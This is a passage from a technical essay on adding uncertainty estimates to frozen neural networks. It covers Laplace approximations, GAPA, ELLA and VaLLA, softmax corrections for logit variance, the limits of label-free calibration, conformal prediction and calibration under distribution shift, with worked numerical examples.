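$$H = \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i f(x_i) f(x_i)^T + aI.$$

The Jacobian of the output with respect to $w$ is just $f(x)^T$, so the variance of the prediction is

$$\text{Var}(x) = f(x)^T \left(\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i f(x_i) f(x_i)^T + aI\right)^{-1} f(x).$$

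For given $s^2$ and $a$, this formula needs only the cached activations. It is also exact because $L$ is quadratic in $w$, so the expansion omits no terms.

Take four cached inputs with feature vectors (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 1), and let $s^2 = a = 1$. Then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 9 \\ 9 & 11 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{40}\begin{pmatrix} 11 & -9 \\ -9 & 11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

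A new input with features (1, 1) has variance 4/40 = 0.1, and one with features (1, −1) has variance 40/40 = 1. Before any data, both had variance 2. The cached inputs constrain the sum of the two weights tightly but their difference only weakly, and the prediction at (1, −1) depends on that difference.

The formula resembles the squared Mahalanobis distance, but it measures from the origin rather than the mean of the cache. Halving a feature vector therefore cuts its variance to a quarter. The short vectors that Müller and Hein found for single-colour images would get a low variance here too. However, a bias term, which acts as an extra feature always equal to 1, keeps the variance above zero.

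For a softmax, each cached input counts in proportion to the uncertainty of the network's prediction for it. With two classes and one logit, the factor $1/s^2$ becomes $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and 0.001 for one of 99.9%. So a thousand training inputs predicted with 99.9% confidence count for as much as four predicted at 50%. If a network predicts all its training inputs with near certainty, the cache hardly reduces the variance, which then depends mostly on the prior.

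### Where labels come back in

Someone still has to choose the noise variance $s^2$ and the prior precision $a$. In the two-feature example, raising $s^2$ from 1 to 4 raises the variance at (1, 1) from 0.10 to 0.35 and the variance at (1, −1) from 1.0 to 1.6. Lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.1 instead leaves the variance at (1, 1) almost unchanged and raises the variance at (1, −1) to 1.8. The prior therefore matters most for unfamiliar inputs, which the module is meant to detect.

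Estimating the noise variance requires labels. Edeling and Coveney use the average squared difference between the outcomes and the network's predictions. This estimate is too low if it is computed on training data and the network has fitted the noise.

The usual way to set the prior precision is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over all weights that the prior allows. This sounds as if it must use labels. But the labels enter the Laplace version only through the training loss at the fixed weights, which does not depend on $a$. Edeling and Coveney's condition for the best value, rewritten in the notation used here, is

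$$\lVert w^* \rVert^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{\lambda_i + a}\right),$$

where $w^*$ are the trained weights and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the data part of $H$. In the example these are 19 and 1, so trained weights of (1, 1) would give $a \approx 0.76$. A classifier has no $s^2$, so its prior precision can be set this way without labels. In regression, the eigenvalues depend on $s^2$ and so on labels. The condition also works badly for a whole network. Edeling and Coveney found that it gave far too wide a prior there, because the data say nothing about most directions, and they apply it only to a few well-determined ones.

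Another way to choose the prior without labels is to calculate it from the training settings. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Deng, Zhou and Zhu, 2022) sets the prior variance to $1/(N\gamma)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ is the weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights. With 50,000 images and a weight decay of 0.0005, this gives 0.04. People who received only the weights may not know the weight decay.

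Common software is designed for labelled data. According to its documentation, *Laplace*, a PyTorch library introduced in *Laplace Redux* (2021), takes data as pairs of inputs and labels. The noise level and prior precision default to 1. The library's tuning function maximises the marginal likelihood by default, but it also offers a grid search, which the documentation demonstrates on a validation set. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer library with the same two options: marginal likelihood, or a score such as negative log-likelihood on labelled data.

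Because the Gauss–Newton matrix does not depend on labels, placeholder labels would in principle give a classifier the same covariance as real ones, but they would make any tuning against a labelled score meaningless. In regression, the noise level can matter a great deal. In a small test by Weber and colleagues, the last-layer version's negative log-likelihood was 1.53 when a grid search on the marginal likelihood set only the prior, and 0.48 when gradient descent on the same objective also set the noise.

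### What the whole network costs

Treating every weight as uncertain can detect uncertainty that isn't visible in the last layer's features, but it requires enormous matrices. For a standard 50-layer image network with 25.6 million weights and 1,000 classes, at 4 bytes per number, the Jacobian for one image takes 102 GB and the curvature matrix takes 2.6 million GB. Every practical version therefore simplifies the curvature, and the simplification affects which inputs look uncertain.

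The diagonal version keeps one curvature value per weight and ignores how a change in one weight can offset a change in another. Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) keeps one block per layer, so it ignores only correlations between layers. It approximates each block by combining two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this replaces 69 billion numbers with about 524,000, and the block can be inverted by inverting the two small matrices.

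Low-rank versions keep only the directions in weight space with the highest curvature. The Lanczos algorithm finds these without ever forming the matrix, since it only needs products of the matrix with vectors, and each product takes one forward and one backward pass per input. What happens to the remaining directions differs between methods. *laplax* gives them their full prior variance, whereas Edeling and Coveney hold them fixed. The two-feature example shows how much this matters:

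| Curvature kept | Variance at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal only | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Top direction, prior variance elsewhere | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Top direction, nothing elsewhere | 0.10 | 0 |

The diagonal version can't tell the familiar input from the unfamiliar one. The last version, which varies only the high-curvature directions, assigns more uncertainty to the familiar input because the data determined those directions best. Real networks have many more directions, so the error may be less severe, but a low-rank method that fixes the rest of the weights inherently tends to miss unfamiliar inputs.

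**ELLA**, the method of Deng and colleagues, is also of the last type. It uses the fact that the linearised variance is a Gaussian-process variance whose kernel is the neural tangent kernel, $J(x)J(x')^T$. ELLA computes gradients for 2,000 random pairs of a training input and a class, and extracts the 20 main directions $v_1, \dots, v_{20}$ from them. It then describes each input by how fast the outputs change along those directions:

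$$\varphi(x) = [\,J(x)v_1, \dots, J(x)v_{20}\,].$$

The rest of the calculation is the same as for the last layer, with $\varphi$ in place of the activations and only a 20 × 20 matrix to invert. A forward pass with an extra derivative calculation gives each $J(x)v_k$ without forming the Jacobian. The method must store 20 vectors as large as the network and run 20 such passes per prediction. Deng and colleagues prove a bound on ELLA's error, but one term in it equals the prior variance and does not shrink however many pairs they sample. This term matches the variance missing from the unused directions.

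On a ten-class image dataset, ELLA gave much better calibrated probabilities than the full-network diagonal and KFAC versions. Those two did far worse than the unmodified network, and Deng and colleagues could not identify why. But ELLA's probabilities first improved and then deteriorated as it processed more training data, because the variance kept shrinking. To prevent this, they suggest stopping when the negative log-likelihood on a validation set starts to rise. If there is no validation set, they suggest using heavily distorted training images instead. Both options need labels, even though computing ELLA's curvature doesn't.

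**VaLLA** instead summarises the training data with inducing points, as in Titsias's sparse Gaussian processes. Ortega, Rodriguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2024) introduced it in *Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*. VaLLA keeps the neural tangent kernel and learns the inducing points and the variance from small batches of labelled data, so an update does not need the whole training set. It still needs Jacobians while learning and for each prediction, and it usually uses a labelled validation set to decide when to stop learning.

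A 2026 follow-up, *Scalable Linearized Laplace Approximation via Surrogate Neural Kernel*, trains a second network whose features reproduce the tangent kernel, which avoids computing large Jacobians. Deliberately biasing the learned kernel significantly improved OOD detection, so matching the Laplace variance more closely does not necessarily make a better detector.

### How fast should the variance shrink?

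Edeling and Coveney attack the shrinking variance by changing the posterior itself. Along a direction whose curvature in the average loss is $\lambda_j$, their variance is

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + a}.$$

Standard Bayesian inference sums the loss over the $N$ training examples, which for a classifier means $\beta = N$. The proposed alternative uses the average loss, which means $\beta = 1$. With $\lambda_j = a = 1$ and $N = 1000$, the variance is 0.001 for $\beta = N$ and 0.5 for $\beta = 1$.

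They then add directions, starting with the highest curvature, until 90% intervals contain 90% of held-out outcomes. On a noisy curve with 50 training points, the standard version needed 31 directions and the version with the average loss needed 2. For predicting concrete strength, 3 directions were enough with the average loss, while the standard version's intervals still covered only about 60% of outcomes with 50 directions. These intervals come from running the actual network with random weights, so they do not keep the original prediction as their mean.

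The averaged version needs few resources, but its variance no longer falls as similar training data accumulate, so it is hard to call it epistemic uncertainty. It matches observed errors because the number of directions was chosen using labelled data. There was no such check for a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. In that model, the averaged version with 3 directions cut the number of chemically valid strings from 8,692 to 4,435 out of 10,000, while the standard version left it almost unchanged at 8,732.

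### Fixing the mean and learning the variance

In a paper revised in June 2026, Ortega and colleagues place a Gaussian process directly on the network's output, without linking it to the weights. Their method, the fixed-mean Gaussian process, uses separate sets of inducing points for the mean and the variance. If the kernel is universal, meaning that its combinations can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, some choice of inducing points for the mean brings it as close as desired to the network's output. The method uses the network's output as the mean, so those points don't have to be found.

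Only the variance remains to be learned:

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^T (K + B)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

This is the usual formula with a learned matrix $B$ in place of $s^2 I$. The kernel settings and the inducing points are also learned. Since this variance could take almost any value, the method needs labels to fit it, as the 2025 version of GAPA did.

The ordinary variational objective fails here. For one regression example with error $e = y - g(x)$, the part that depends on the data is

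$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{e^2}{2s^2} - \frac{v}{2s^2}.$$

The mean is fixed, so $e$ cannot change, and $v$ enters the objective only as a penalty. The objective also penalises any difference between the posterior and the prior, but shrinking the kernel's amplitude to zero removes that difference. The optimum is therefore zero variance, as with GAPA's marginal likelihood. In a test on predicting songs' release years, the amplitude did fall to zero.

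Ortega and colleagues therefore average the probability of the outcome before taking its logarithm, which gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl(2\pi(s^2 + v)\bigr) - \frac{e^2}{2(s^2+v)}.$$

The new objective favors a large variance when the error is large. With $e = 2$ and $s^2 = 1$, it is highest at $v = 3$, while the ordinary objective is highest at $v = 0$. The penalty for differing from the prior still applies.

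This prevented the collapse on the release years, but the separate noise variance $s^2$ went to zero instead. The learned $v$ then accounted for all the error, whether it came from missing data or from noise. The method fits its error bars to the network's mistakes, and a large $v$ alone does not show that an input is unfamiliar. The method was also among the weaker ones at separating house numbers from ordinary photographs, which Ortega and colleagues attribute to their choice of kernel.

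The method needs no gradients of the frozen network, so it also works when the weights are inaccessible. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with CLIP, using its class scores as the mean and the dot product of two images' CLIP embeddings as the kernel. They did not have CLIP's weights or training data, but they needed the embeddings and a labelled set of images for the new task. This kernel would not work with a service that returns only class scores.

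The results were mixed. On a 100-class dataset, negative log-likelihood fell from 1.43 to 1.38, but expected calibration error rose from 0.026 to 0.107. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.4%, which shows that keeping the mean logits fixed does not guarantee that the predicted classes stay the same.

### What each method needs

The table counts only what a method needs after the network's own training. "Gradients" means derivatives with respect to the network's weights.

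| Method | Network weights | Gradients | Cached activations | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian | No | No | Mean and covariance | No |
| GAPA (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Only for noise in regression |
| Last-layer Laplace | Last layer at most | No | Sum of products | For noise; often for the prior |
| Full-network Laplace with KFAC | Yes | Yes | No | For noise; often for the prior |
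| ELLA | Yes | Yes | No | For early stopping |
| VaLLA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Laplace active subspaces | Yes | Yes | No | For noise and number of directions |
| Fixed-mean Gaussian process | No | No | If the kernel uses them | Yes |

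## Turning a variance into a probability

GAPA and the Laplace approximation give each logit a variance, but a car that brakes when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 5% needs a probability, which a short formula can compute from the logit and its variance. Whether that probability is calibrated depends on the size of the variance, which can't be determined from the cached activations.

### From logit variance to confidence

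When the logits are uncertain, the probability of a class is its softmax output averaged over all the values the logits might take. For Gaussian logits this average has no exact formula. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference $a$ between the logits and reduces to the sigmoid $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The usual approximation replaces the sigmoid with $\Phi(\lambda a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, because the average of $\Phi$ over a Gaussian does have a formula. As *MALIBO* (2023) explains, $\lambda$ should give both curves the same slope. At zero the slopes are $1/4$ and $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so $\lambda^2 = \pi/8$. For a difference with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the average is then about

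$$\sigma\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + (\pi/8)\,v}}\right).$$

Bergna and colleagues apply this correction to each logit separately, for any number of classes:

$$p_k \approx \frac{\exp\left(\mu_k / \sqrt{1 + (\pi/8)\,v_k}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\mu_j / \sqrt{1 + (\pi/8)\,v_j}\right)}.$$

Logits of 4 and 0 with no variance give a confidence of 98%. If both have a variance of 10, the divisor is 2.22, the scaled logits are 1.80 and 0, and the confidence is 86%. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (Lu, Ie and Sha, 2020) describes such a divisor as a temperature that adapts to the input. If all classes have the same variance, the correction can only lower the confidence, so it can't fix an underconfident network.

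The formula understates the effect in this example because the prediction depends on the difference between the logits, which has a variance of 20 if the logits are independent. Lu and colleagues also give a version that uses the variance of the difference. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) derives another approximation, which averages each exponential in the softmax before dividing. This adds $v_k/2$ to each logit, so equal variances cancel out.

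| Calculation for logits 4 and 0, each with variance 10 | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the variance | 98% |
| Averaging each exponential first | 98% |
| GAPA's formula | 86% |
| Using the variance of the difference | 79% |
| Exact average for independent logits | 80% |

If the errors in the two logits have a covariance of 8, the variance of the difference is only 4 and the confidence should be about 92%. GAPA's formula doesn't include covariances, so it would still give 86%.

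Another problem is that when the variances are unequal, adding 1 to every logit can change the result of GAPA's formula, although it leaves an ordinary softmax unchanged. With variances of 10 and 0, logits of 4 and 0 give the first class a probability of 86%, while logits of 5 and 1 give it 78%. Unequal variances can also change which class has the highest probability.

### Sampling the logits and splitting the entropy

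For LLaMA, Bergna and colleagues sample the logits instead. After a single pass through the network, they draw 512 random sets of logits for the 512 highest-scoring tokens at each position. They apply the softmax to each set, which gives predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(S)}$ with average $\bar p$. This takes fairly little compute because it doesn't rerun the network. Mucsányi and colleagues found that drawing 1,000 samples added about 7% to the time of a forward pass on a 50-layer image network.

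The samples also allow a split into two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. The split is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p^{(s)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p^{(s)})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose one sample gives two classes probabilities of 98% and 2%, and another gives them 2% and 98%. The average is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of 0.693. The aleatoric part is 0.098 and the epistemic part is 0.595, because the samples are confident but disagree. If both samples gave 50% for each class, the total would be the same, but all of it would be aleatoric.

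The aleatoric and epistemic parts are not fully separate, because the variance of the logits affects both. If an input's two logits are both 0 and have no variance, its uncertainty is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If each logit instead has a variance of 10, the total is still 0.69, but the aleatoric part falls to 0.27 and the epistemic part rises to 0.43. The aleatoric part falls only because most of the sampled logits strongly favour one class, not because the outcome is less noisy.

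*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large benchmark in which the aleatoric and epistemic parts of uncertainty had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on a ten-class photograph dataset, so they mostly ordered the images the same way. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that the epistemic part measures divergence between predictions rather than ignorance. The epistemic part can also shrink as models grow, even when training data remain limited, according to work cited in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026). It may still be useful for ranking inputs by unfamiliarity, but its value doesn't measure how much knowledge the model lacks.

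### What sets the size of the variance

Every probability above depends on $v$. GAPA derives its scale from the spread of the activations over the training inputs, which has no necessary relation to how often the network is wrong. Doubling the kernel's amplitude multiplies every variance by four:

| Kernel amplitude | Variance of each logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 94% |
| Original | 10 | 86% |
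| Double | 40 | 73% |

The network, the cache and the order of inputs by variance are the same in all three rows, but the probabilities differ for every input unless its variance is zero or its logits are tied. Half the amplitude is correct if the network classifies 94% of inputs like this one correctly, and double is correct if it classifies 73% correctly, but the cache can't be used to determine which is the case.

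### Why inputs alone cannot secure calibration

A better formula for the amplitude would not remove the difficulty, which applies to any module that uses no labels. The argument has three premises:

1. A label-free module computes its probabilities from the frozen network, the reference inputs and the new input.
2. Two worlds can share the same frozen network and the same inputs but have different label frequencies, so that the network's predictions are right at different rates.
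3. A module is calibrated only if its probabilities match the rate at which the predictions are right.

Suppose the module gives a confidence of 86% to 1,000 scans. The network classifies 860 of them correctly in world A but only 600 in world B. By the first premise, the module's output is 86% in both worlds, so by the third premise it is miscalibrated in world B. A module that gave 60% would be calibrated in world B but not in world A. Randomizing the output wouldn't help, because its distribution would be the same in both worlds.

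The argument shows that we cannot establish from the inputs alone that a label-free module is calibrated, though its scale may happen to be right in the actual world. The argument doesn't affect the detection of unfamiliar inputs, because a scan that is far from the cache in one world is also far from it in the other.

### The labels behind the weights

One objection to the second premise is that the training labels shaped the weights. Different label frequencies would have produced a different network, so the frozen network already contains information about those frequencies.

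The weights may hold some information about the true frequency. If the training set contained 1,000 scans of one type and 90% were labelled "ill", the true frequency is unlikely to be 60%. But suppose it contained only one scan of a rare type, also labelled "ill". That label has a probability of 0.9 if 90% of such patients are ill and 0.6 if 60% are. Either case can produce the same training set, and therefore the same weights. The weights hold the least information about rare inputs, whose confidence the module is meant to correct. The true frequency may also change after training, for example because the network moves to a hospital with different patients.

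With further assumptions, the information in the weights can be enough. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) study losses such as negative log-likelihood, whose expected value is lowest for the true probabilities. They prove that a network is close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment of its predictions would reduce the loss by much, a condition they consider plausible for well-trained networks. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) links a similar condition to training with a penalty on large weights. Either result helps in use only if the condition holds on fresh data as well as on the training set, and if later inputs and labels follow the same distribution.

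However, these assumptions support the network's own softmax probabilities, not the added variance. If the softmax is already calibrated on ordinary inputs, using the variance to lower its confidence there makes it underconfident. This may be why GAPA raised a digit classifier's expected calibration error from 0.005 to 0.016.

Justifying the size of the variance requires an assumption about how quickly errors increase with distance from the training data. In the Laplace approximation, this assumption comes from the prior over the weights and the model of the outcomes. If both were correct and the calculation were exact, the probabilities would be calibrated on average over the possible true weights under the prior, but they could still be wrong for any particular set of true weights.

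### Regression needs the outcomes

A classifier's softmax gives an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, learned from labels, but a regression network trained on squared error gives no such estimate. A network that predicts house prices, for example, learns the average price of each type of house, and that average is the same whether prices usually fall within €5,000 or €50,000 of it. Analyzing the activations can't reliably recover this spread, so estimating it requires known prices.

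In GAPA, the noise head does this. It is a small side network trained on known outcomes, and it can compensate for a wrong kernel amplitude on familiar inputs while leaving the error uncorrected elsewhere. Suppose the average squared error on labelled houses is 25 and GAPA's variance there is 4. The head should then learn a noise variance of 21. Doubling the amplitude quadruples GAPA's variance to 16, and the head should learn 9 instead. The total is 25 either way, so both amplitudes fit the labelled houses equally well. But suppose GAPA originally gives an unfamiliar house a variance of 40, and assume the head gives it the same noise variance as the labelled houses. The total is then 40 + 21 = 61 with the original amplitude and 160 + 9 = 169 with the doubled one.

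### What a small labelled set adds

For a classifier, the simplest use of labelled examples is to fit two numbers, a temperature $T$ and a variance scale $b$:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\mu}{T\sqrt{1 + (\pi/8)\,b\,v}}\right).$$

Lu and colleagues tune two similar numbers, $T$ and $b$, on held-out examples. Setting $b = 0$ gives ordinary temperature scaling, and also setting $T = 1$ gives the original network. Fitting by negative log-likelihood can therefore set $b = 0$ and ignore the variance if it doesn't help.

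The choice of inputs to label matters as much as the number of labels. For ordinary inputs with logits of 4 and 0 and a variance of only 0.1, raising $b$ from 1 to 4 lowers the confidence from 98.1% to 97.6%, and detecting that difference with reasonable reliability would take more than 4,000 labels. For unfamiliar inputs with a variance of 10, the same change lowers the confidence from 86% to 73%, and detecting that difference would take only about 40. When only a few inputs can be labeled, it is therefore best to include some with high variance.

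The labels also determine what the probabilities mean. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts datasets that give one label per input with datasets that record how people's answers varied. If half of people read a handwritten digit as a 1 and half as a 7, a single label doesn't record that disagreement, and a temperature fitted to such labels may not reproduce it.

**Conformal prediction** uses labelled examples to produce a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest using, for example, 500 examples that the network did not train on. For 90% coverage of a classifier's answers, the steps are:

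1. For each example, compute a score of 1 minus the probability given to the true class.
2. Sort the 500 scores and take the one at position $\lceil 501 \times 0.9 \rceil = 451$.
3. For a new input, include every class whose score would be no higher than that.

If the 451st score is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. An input with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 gets a set of two classes. Formally, if $C(X)$ is the set for a new input $X$ with true answer $Y$, $n$ is the number of labelled examples and $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, then

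$$1 - \alpha \le P(Y \in C(X)) \le 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes no tied scores. Here that means between 90% and 90.2%. The labelled examples and the new input must be exchangeable, as they are if all are independent draws from one source. The network's probabilities can be as wrong as they like, but bad ones lead to uselessly large sets.

In regression, one divides each labelled example's absolute error by the module's standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ and finds the corresponding quantile $\hat q$ of these ratios in the same way. The interval is the prediction plus or minus $\hat q\,\sigma(x)$. Doubling every $\sigma(x)$ halves $\hat q$ and leaves every interval unchanged, so the variance's arbitrary scale doesn't matter, and the variance affects the intervals only through its relative size across inputs.

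Conformal prediction's coverage is an average over inputs. If 90% of inputs are ordinary and have 95% coverage, the other 10% can have only 45% coverage and the average will still be 90%. Conformal prediction also doesn't give a calibrated probability for each class.

The **Evidential Transformation Network** (ETN; Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to learn a correction that depends on the input. It turns the logits into the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. Parameters of (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give average probabilities of 90% and 10%, but the probabilities vary much less around those averages with (90, 10). The sum of the parameters therefore represents the amount of evidence. Chun and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, ordinary classifier training does not determine this sum. A frozen classifier therefore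 lacks a scale for evidence, which is similar to the amplitude being arbitrary in GAPA.

ETN learns that scale with a small side network, which takes the last hidden layer as input and multiplies all of an input's logits by a positive number. ETN averages the results over several random draws of this number. The classifier stays frozen, but the side network needs labelled examples. Chun and colleagues used 2,500 of 50,000 training images, which they had kept out of the classifier's training. They used a fifth of the validation images for ImageNet, and the validation questions with their answers for a language model. ETN ranked correct predictions above errors better than nearly all the other methods they tried, and it preserved accuracy. But ranking doesn't measure whether the probabilities are calibrated, and on the harder ImageNet tests a Laplace approximation was often better at separating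 unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

### Unlabelled data from the new setting

People often have labelled examples from the original setting (the source) but only unlabelled inputs from the setting where they will use the network (the target). *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) shows that calibrating a network on source data can make it worse calibrated on the target. Several methods therefore also use the unlabelled target inputs, but each has to assume something about how the two settings differ.

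Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that some such assumption is necessary. Even knowing the complete labelled source distribution and the complete distribution of target inputs is not enough, in general, to determine a classifier's accuracy on the target.

A medical test illustrates why. In the source hospital, half the patients are ill. The test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so 90% of patients with a positive result are ill. In the target hospital, only 26% of results are positive. There are two possible explanations:

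- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs has changed, but each input means the same as before. A positive result still means a 90% chance of illness.
- **Label shift:** the illness is rarer, but ill and healthy patients produce the same results as before. Then 20% of patients are ill, and a positive result means a 69% chance of illness.

The unlabelled results are identical under both explanations, so a method that assumes the wrong one will be miscalibrated.

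*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that assume covariate shift, CPCS and TransCal. Both weight each labelled source example by how much more common such inputs are in the target, and then fit a temperature. For example, each labelled blurred image counts double if blurred images are twice as common in the target, but weighting can't make up for a source that has no blurred images. For label shift, *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) reweights the source examples by class to estimate the calibration error on the target. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) adapts conformal prediction to label shift.

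Garg and colleagues also estimate accuracy on the target data, but from the network's confidence. If the network is 80% accurate on labelled source examples, they find the confidence threshold that 80% of those examples exceed. If 65% of target inputs exceed that threshold, they estimate an accuracy of 65%. In their tests, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but it fails if the link between confidence and correctness changes between the source and target data.

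*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) combines this estimate with a check of how stable the predictions are under small changes to the input. It then chooses the temperature at which the average confidence equals the estimated accuracy. Matching the averages does not guarantee calibration. For example, if half the predictions have 60% confidence, half have 100%, and both halves are 80% accurate, the averages match but each prediction's confidence is off by 20 percentage points. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a method that also uses the average confidence within separate bins.

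Salvador and colleagues propose distorting labelled source images by several amounts and fitting a temperature to each distorted set. They then use the temperature from the set whose average confidence is closest to that of the target images. This assumes that two shifts with the same effect on average confidence need the same temperature, even if one is blur and the other is a change from photographs to sketches.

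All these methods use labelled source examples at some stage, but *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) needs none for its calibration step. It concerns vision-language models whose text prompt has been adjusted to each test image, which can make them overconfident. The method chooses a temperature that brings the adjusted model's confidence close to the original's, assuming the original was well calibrated. Checking that assumption for a new set of images would require labels.

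## What can be guaranteed and what cannot

A label-free module cannot be guaranteed to give calibrated probabilities, because establishing calibration requires labels. Other guarantees are possible, and several have been proved, but each proof depends on its own assumptions, and some of the guarantees cover less than they seem to.

### Unchanged predictions

Operators can keep a network's predictions unchanged by reporting its original output and treating the uncertainty module's output as a separate number. This works for every method and requires no assumptions about the data.

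A stronger claim for GAPA is that the original output is also the mean of the new probabilistic model. This is true at the layer where GAPA replaces the activation function, and it stays true at the logits if all the later layers are linear. It generally fails after a nonlinear function, because applying the function to the mean input usually doesn't give the mean output. Suppose two later ReLU units compute $|a| = \text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(-a)$ from a Gaussian activation $a$ with mean 0 and variance 1. The original network outputs 0, but the mean of $|a|$ is about 0.80. If $|a|$ is the logit of class B, and class A has a fixed logit of 0.5, the original network chooses A although B has the higher mean logit.

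Bergna and colleagues nevertheless write that stacked GAPA layers preserve the mean predictions exactly. This is true of the means GAPA computes, because its tangent approximation ignores shifts in the mean. But if someone drew activation functions at random from the Gaussian processes, ran the network with each set and averaged the outputs, the average would usually differ from the original output. The linearised Laplace approximation preserves the mean for the same reason and with the same limitation.

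Keeping the mean logits also does not guarantee that the classes keep the same ranking once the variances are used to compute the probabilities. For example, with logits of 2.0 and 1.9, the original softmax gives the first class 52%. If the variances are 10 and 0, GAPA's formula divides the first logit by 2.22, which gives 0.90, and leaves the second unchanged. The first class then gets 27% and the second 73%.

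The reversal in this example arises because the logits are corrected separately. The difference between them has mean 0.1 and variance 10, so averaging correctly gives the first class 51% and keeps it ahead. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that the correction does not move the decision boundary of a binary classifier with a single logit, because it divides the logit by a positive number, which cannot change its sign.

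With three classes, even correct averaging can change which class is most probable. Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9, and only the second is uncertain, with a variance of 10. Before averaging, the first class is the most probable, at 36%. After averaging, the second class has about 42% and the first about 31%, because the uncertain logit is often far above the other two.

Bergna and colleagues state that GAPA matches the original accuracy by construction, which therefore holds only if the reported class comes from the original logits. An operator who combines that class with GAPA's confidence may get odd results, such as the first class being reported with a confidence of 27% in the two-class example.

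### Fewer points, more variance

Bergna and colleagues call GAPA's variance conservative, because using only the nearest inducing points cannot lower it. The proof is short. Let $A$ be the points that GAPA keeps and $B$ the points that it leaves out. After conditioning on $A$, the function still follows a Gaussian process, with an updated kernel $k_A$. Conditioning on $B$ as well means applying the usual variance formula to that kernel:

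$$\text{Var}(f(z) \mid A, B) = k_A(z,z) - \mathbf{c}^T (C + s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{c}.$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ holds the values of $k_A$ between $z$ and the points in $B$, and $C$ holds the values between the points in $B$. The matrix $C + s^2 I$ is positive definite, and so is its inverse, which means that the subtracted term is never negative. Since $k_A(z,z)$ is the variance given $A$ alone,

$$\text{Var}(f(z) \mid A) \ge \text{Var}(f(z) \mid A, B).$$

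In the earlier one-dimensional example, the variance at 0.5 was 0.22 with a single cached point at 1. Adding a second point at 0 reduces it by 0.347²/0.632 = 0.19, to 0.03.

The proof requires both models to have the same kernel settings and noise level, so it doesn't protect against a badly chosen length-scale. For example, with cached points at 0 and 1 and a length-scale of 1, the variance at 3 is 0.97. Removing the point at 0 and raising the length-scale to 3 reduces the variance to 0.36, even though the model has fewer points.

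The argument does not cover the compression to k-means averages, which can lower the variance. Suppose the cache holds points at 0 and 2, and k-means replaces them with their average, 1. For a new input at 1, the variance is 0.35 with the original points but zero with the average, even though no training input was there. This can happen wherever a cluster average falls in a gap between training inputs.

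When the premises hold, the theorem guarantees that the variance from 50 points is at least as large as the variance from all the inducing points. Both variances can still be far too small for the errors the network makes, which do not appear in the theorem.

A larger variance can raise the confidence instead of lowering it. With logits of −1 and −2 and no variance, the first class gets a probability of 73%. If the first logit has a variance of 10, GAPA's formula moves it towards zero, to −0.45, and the probability rises to 82%.

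### The rate of false alarms

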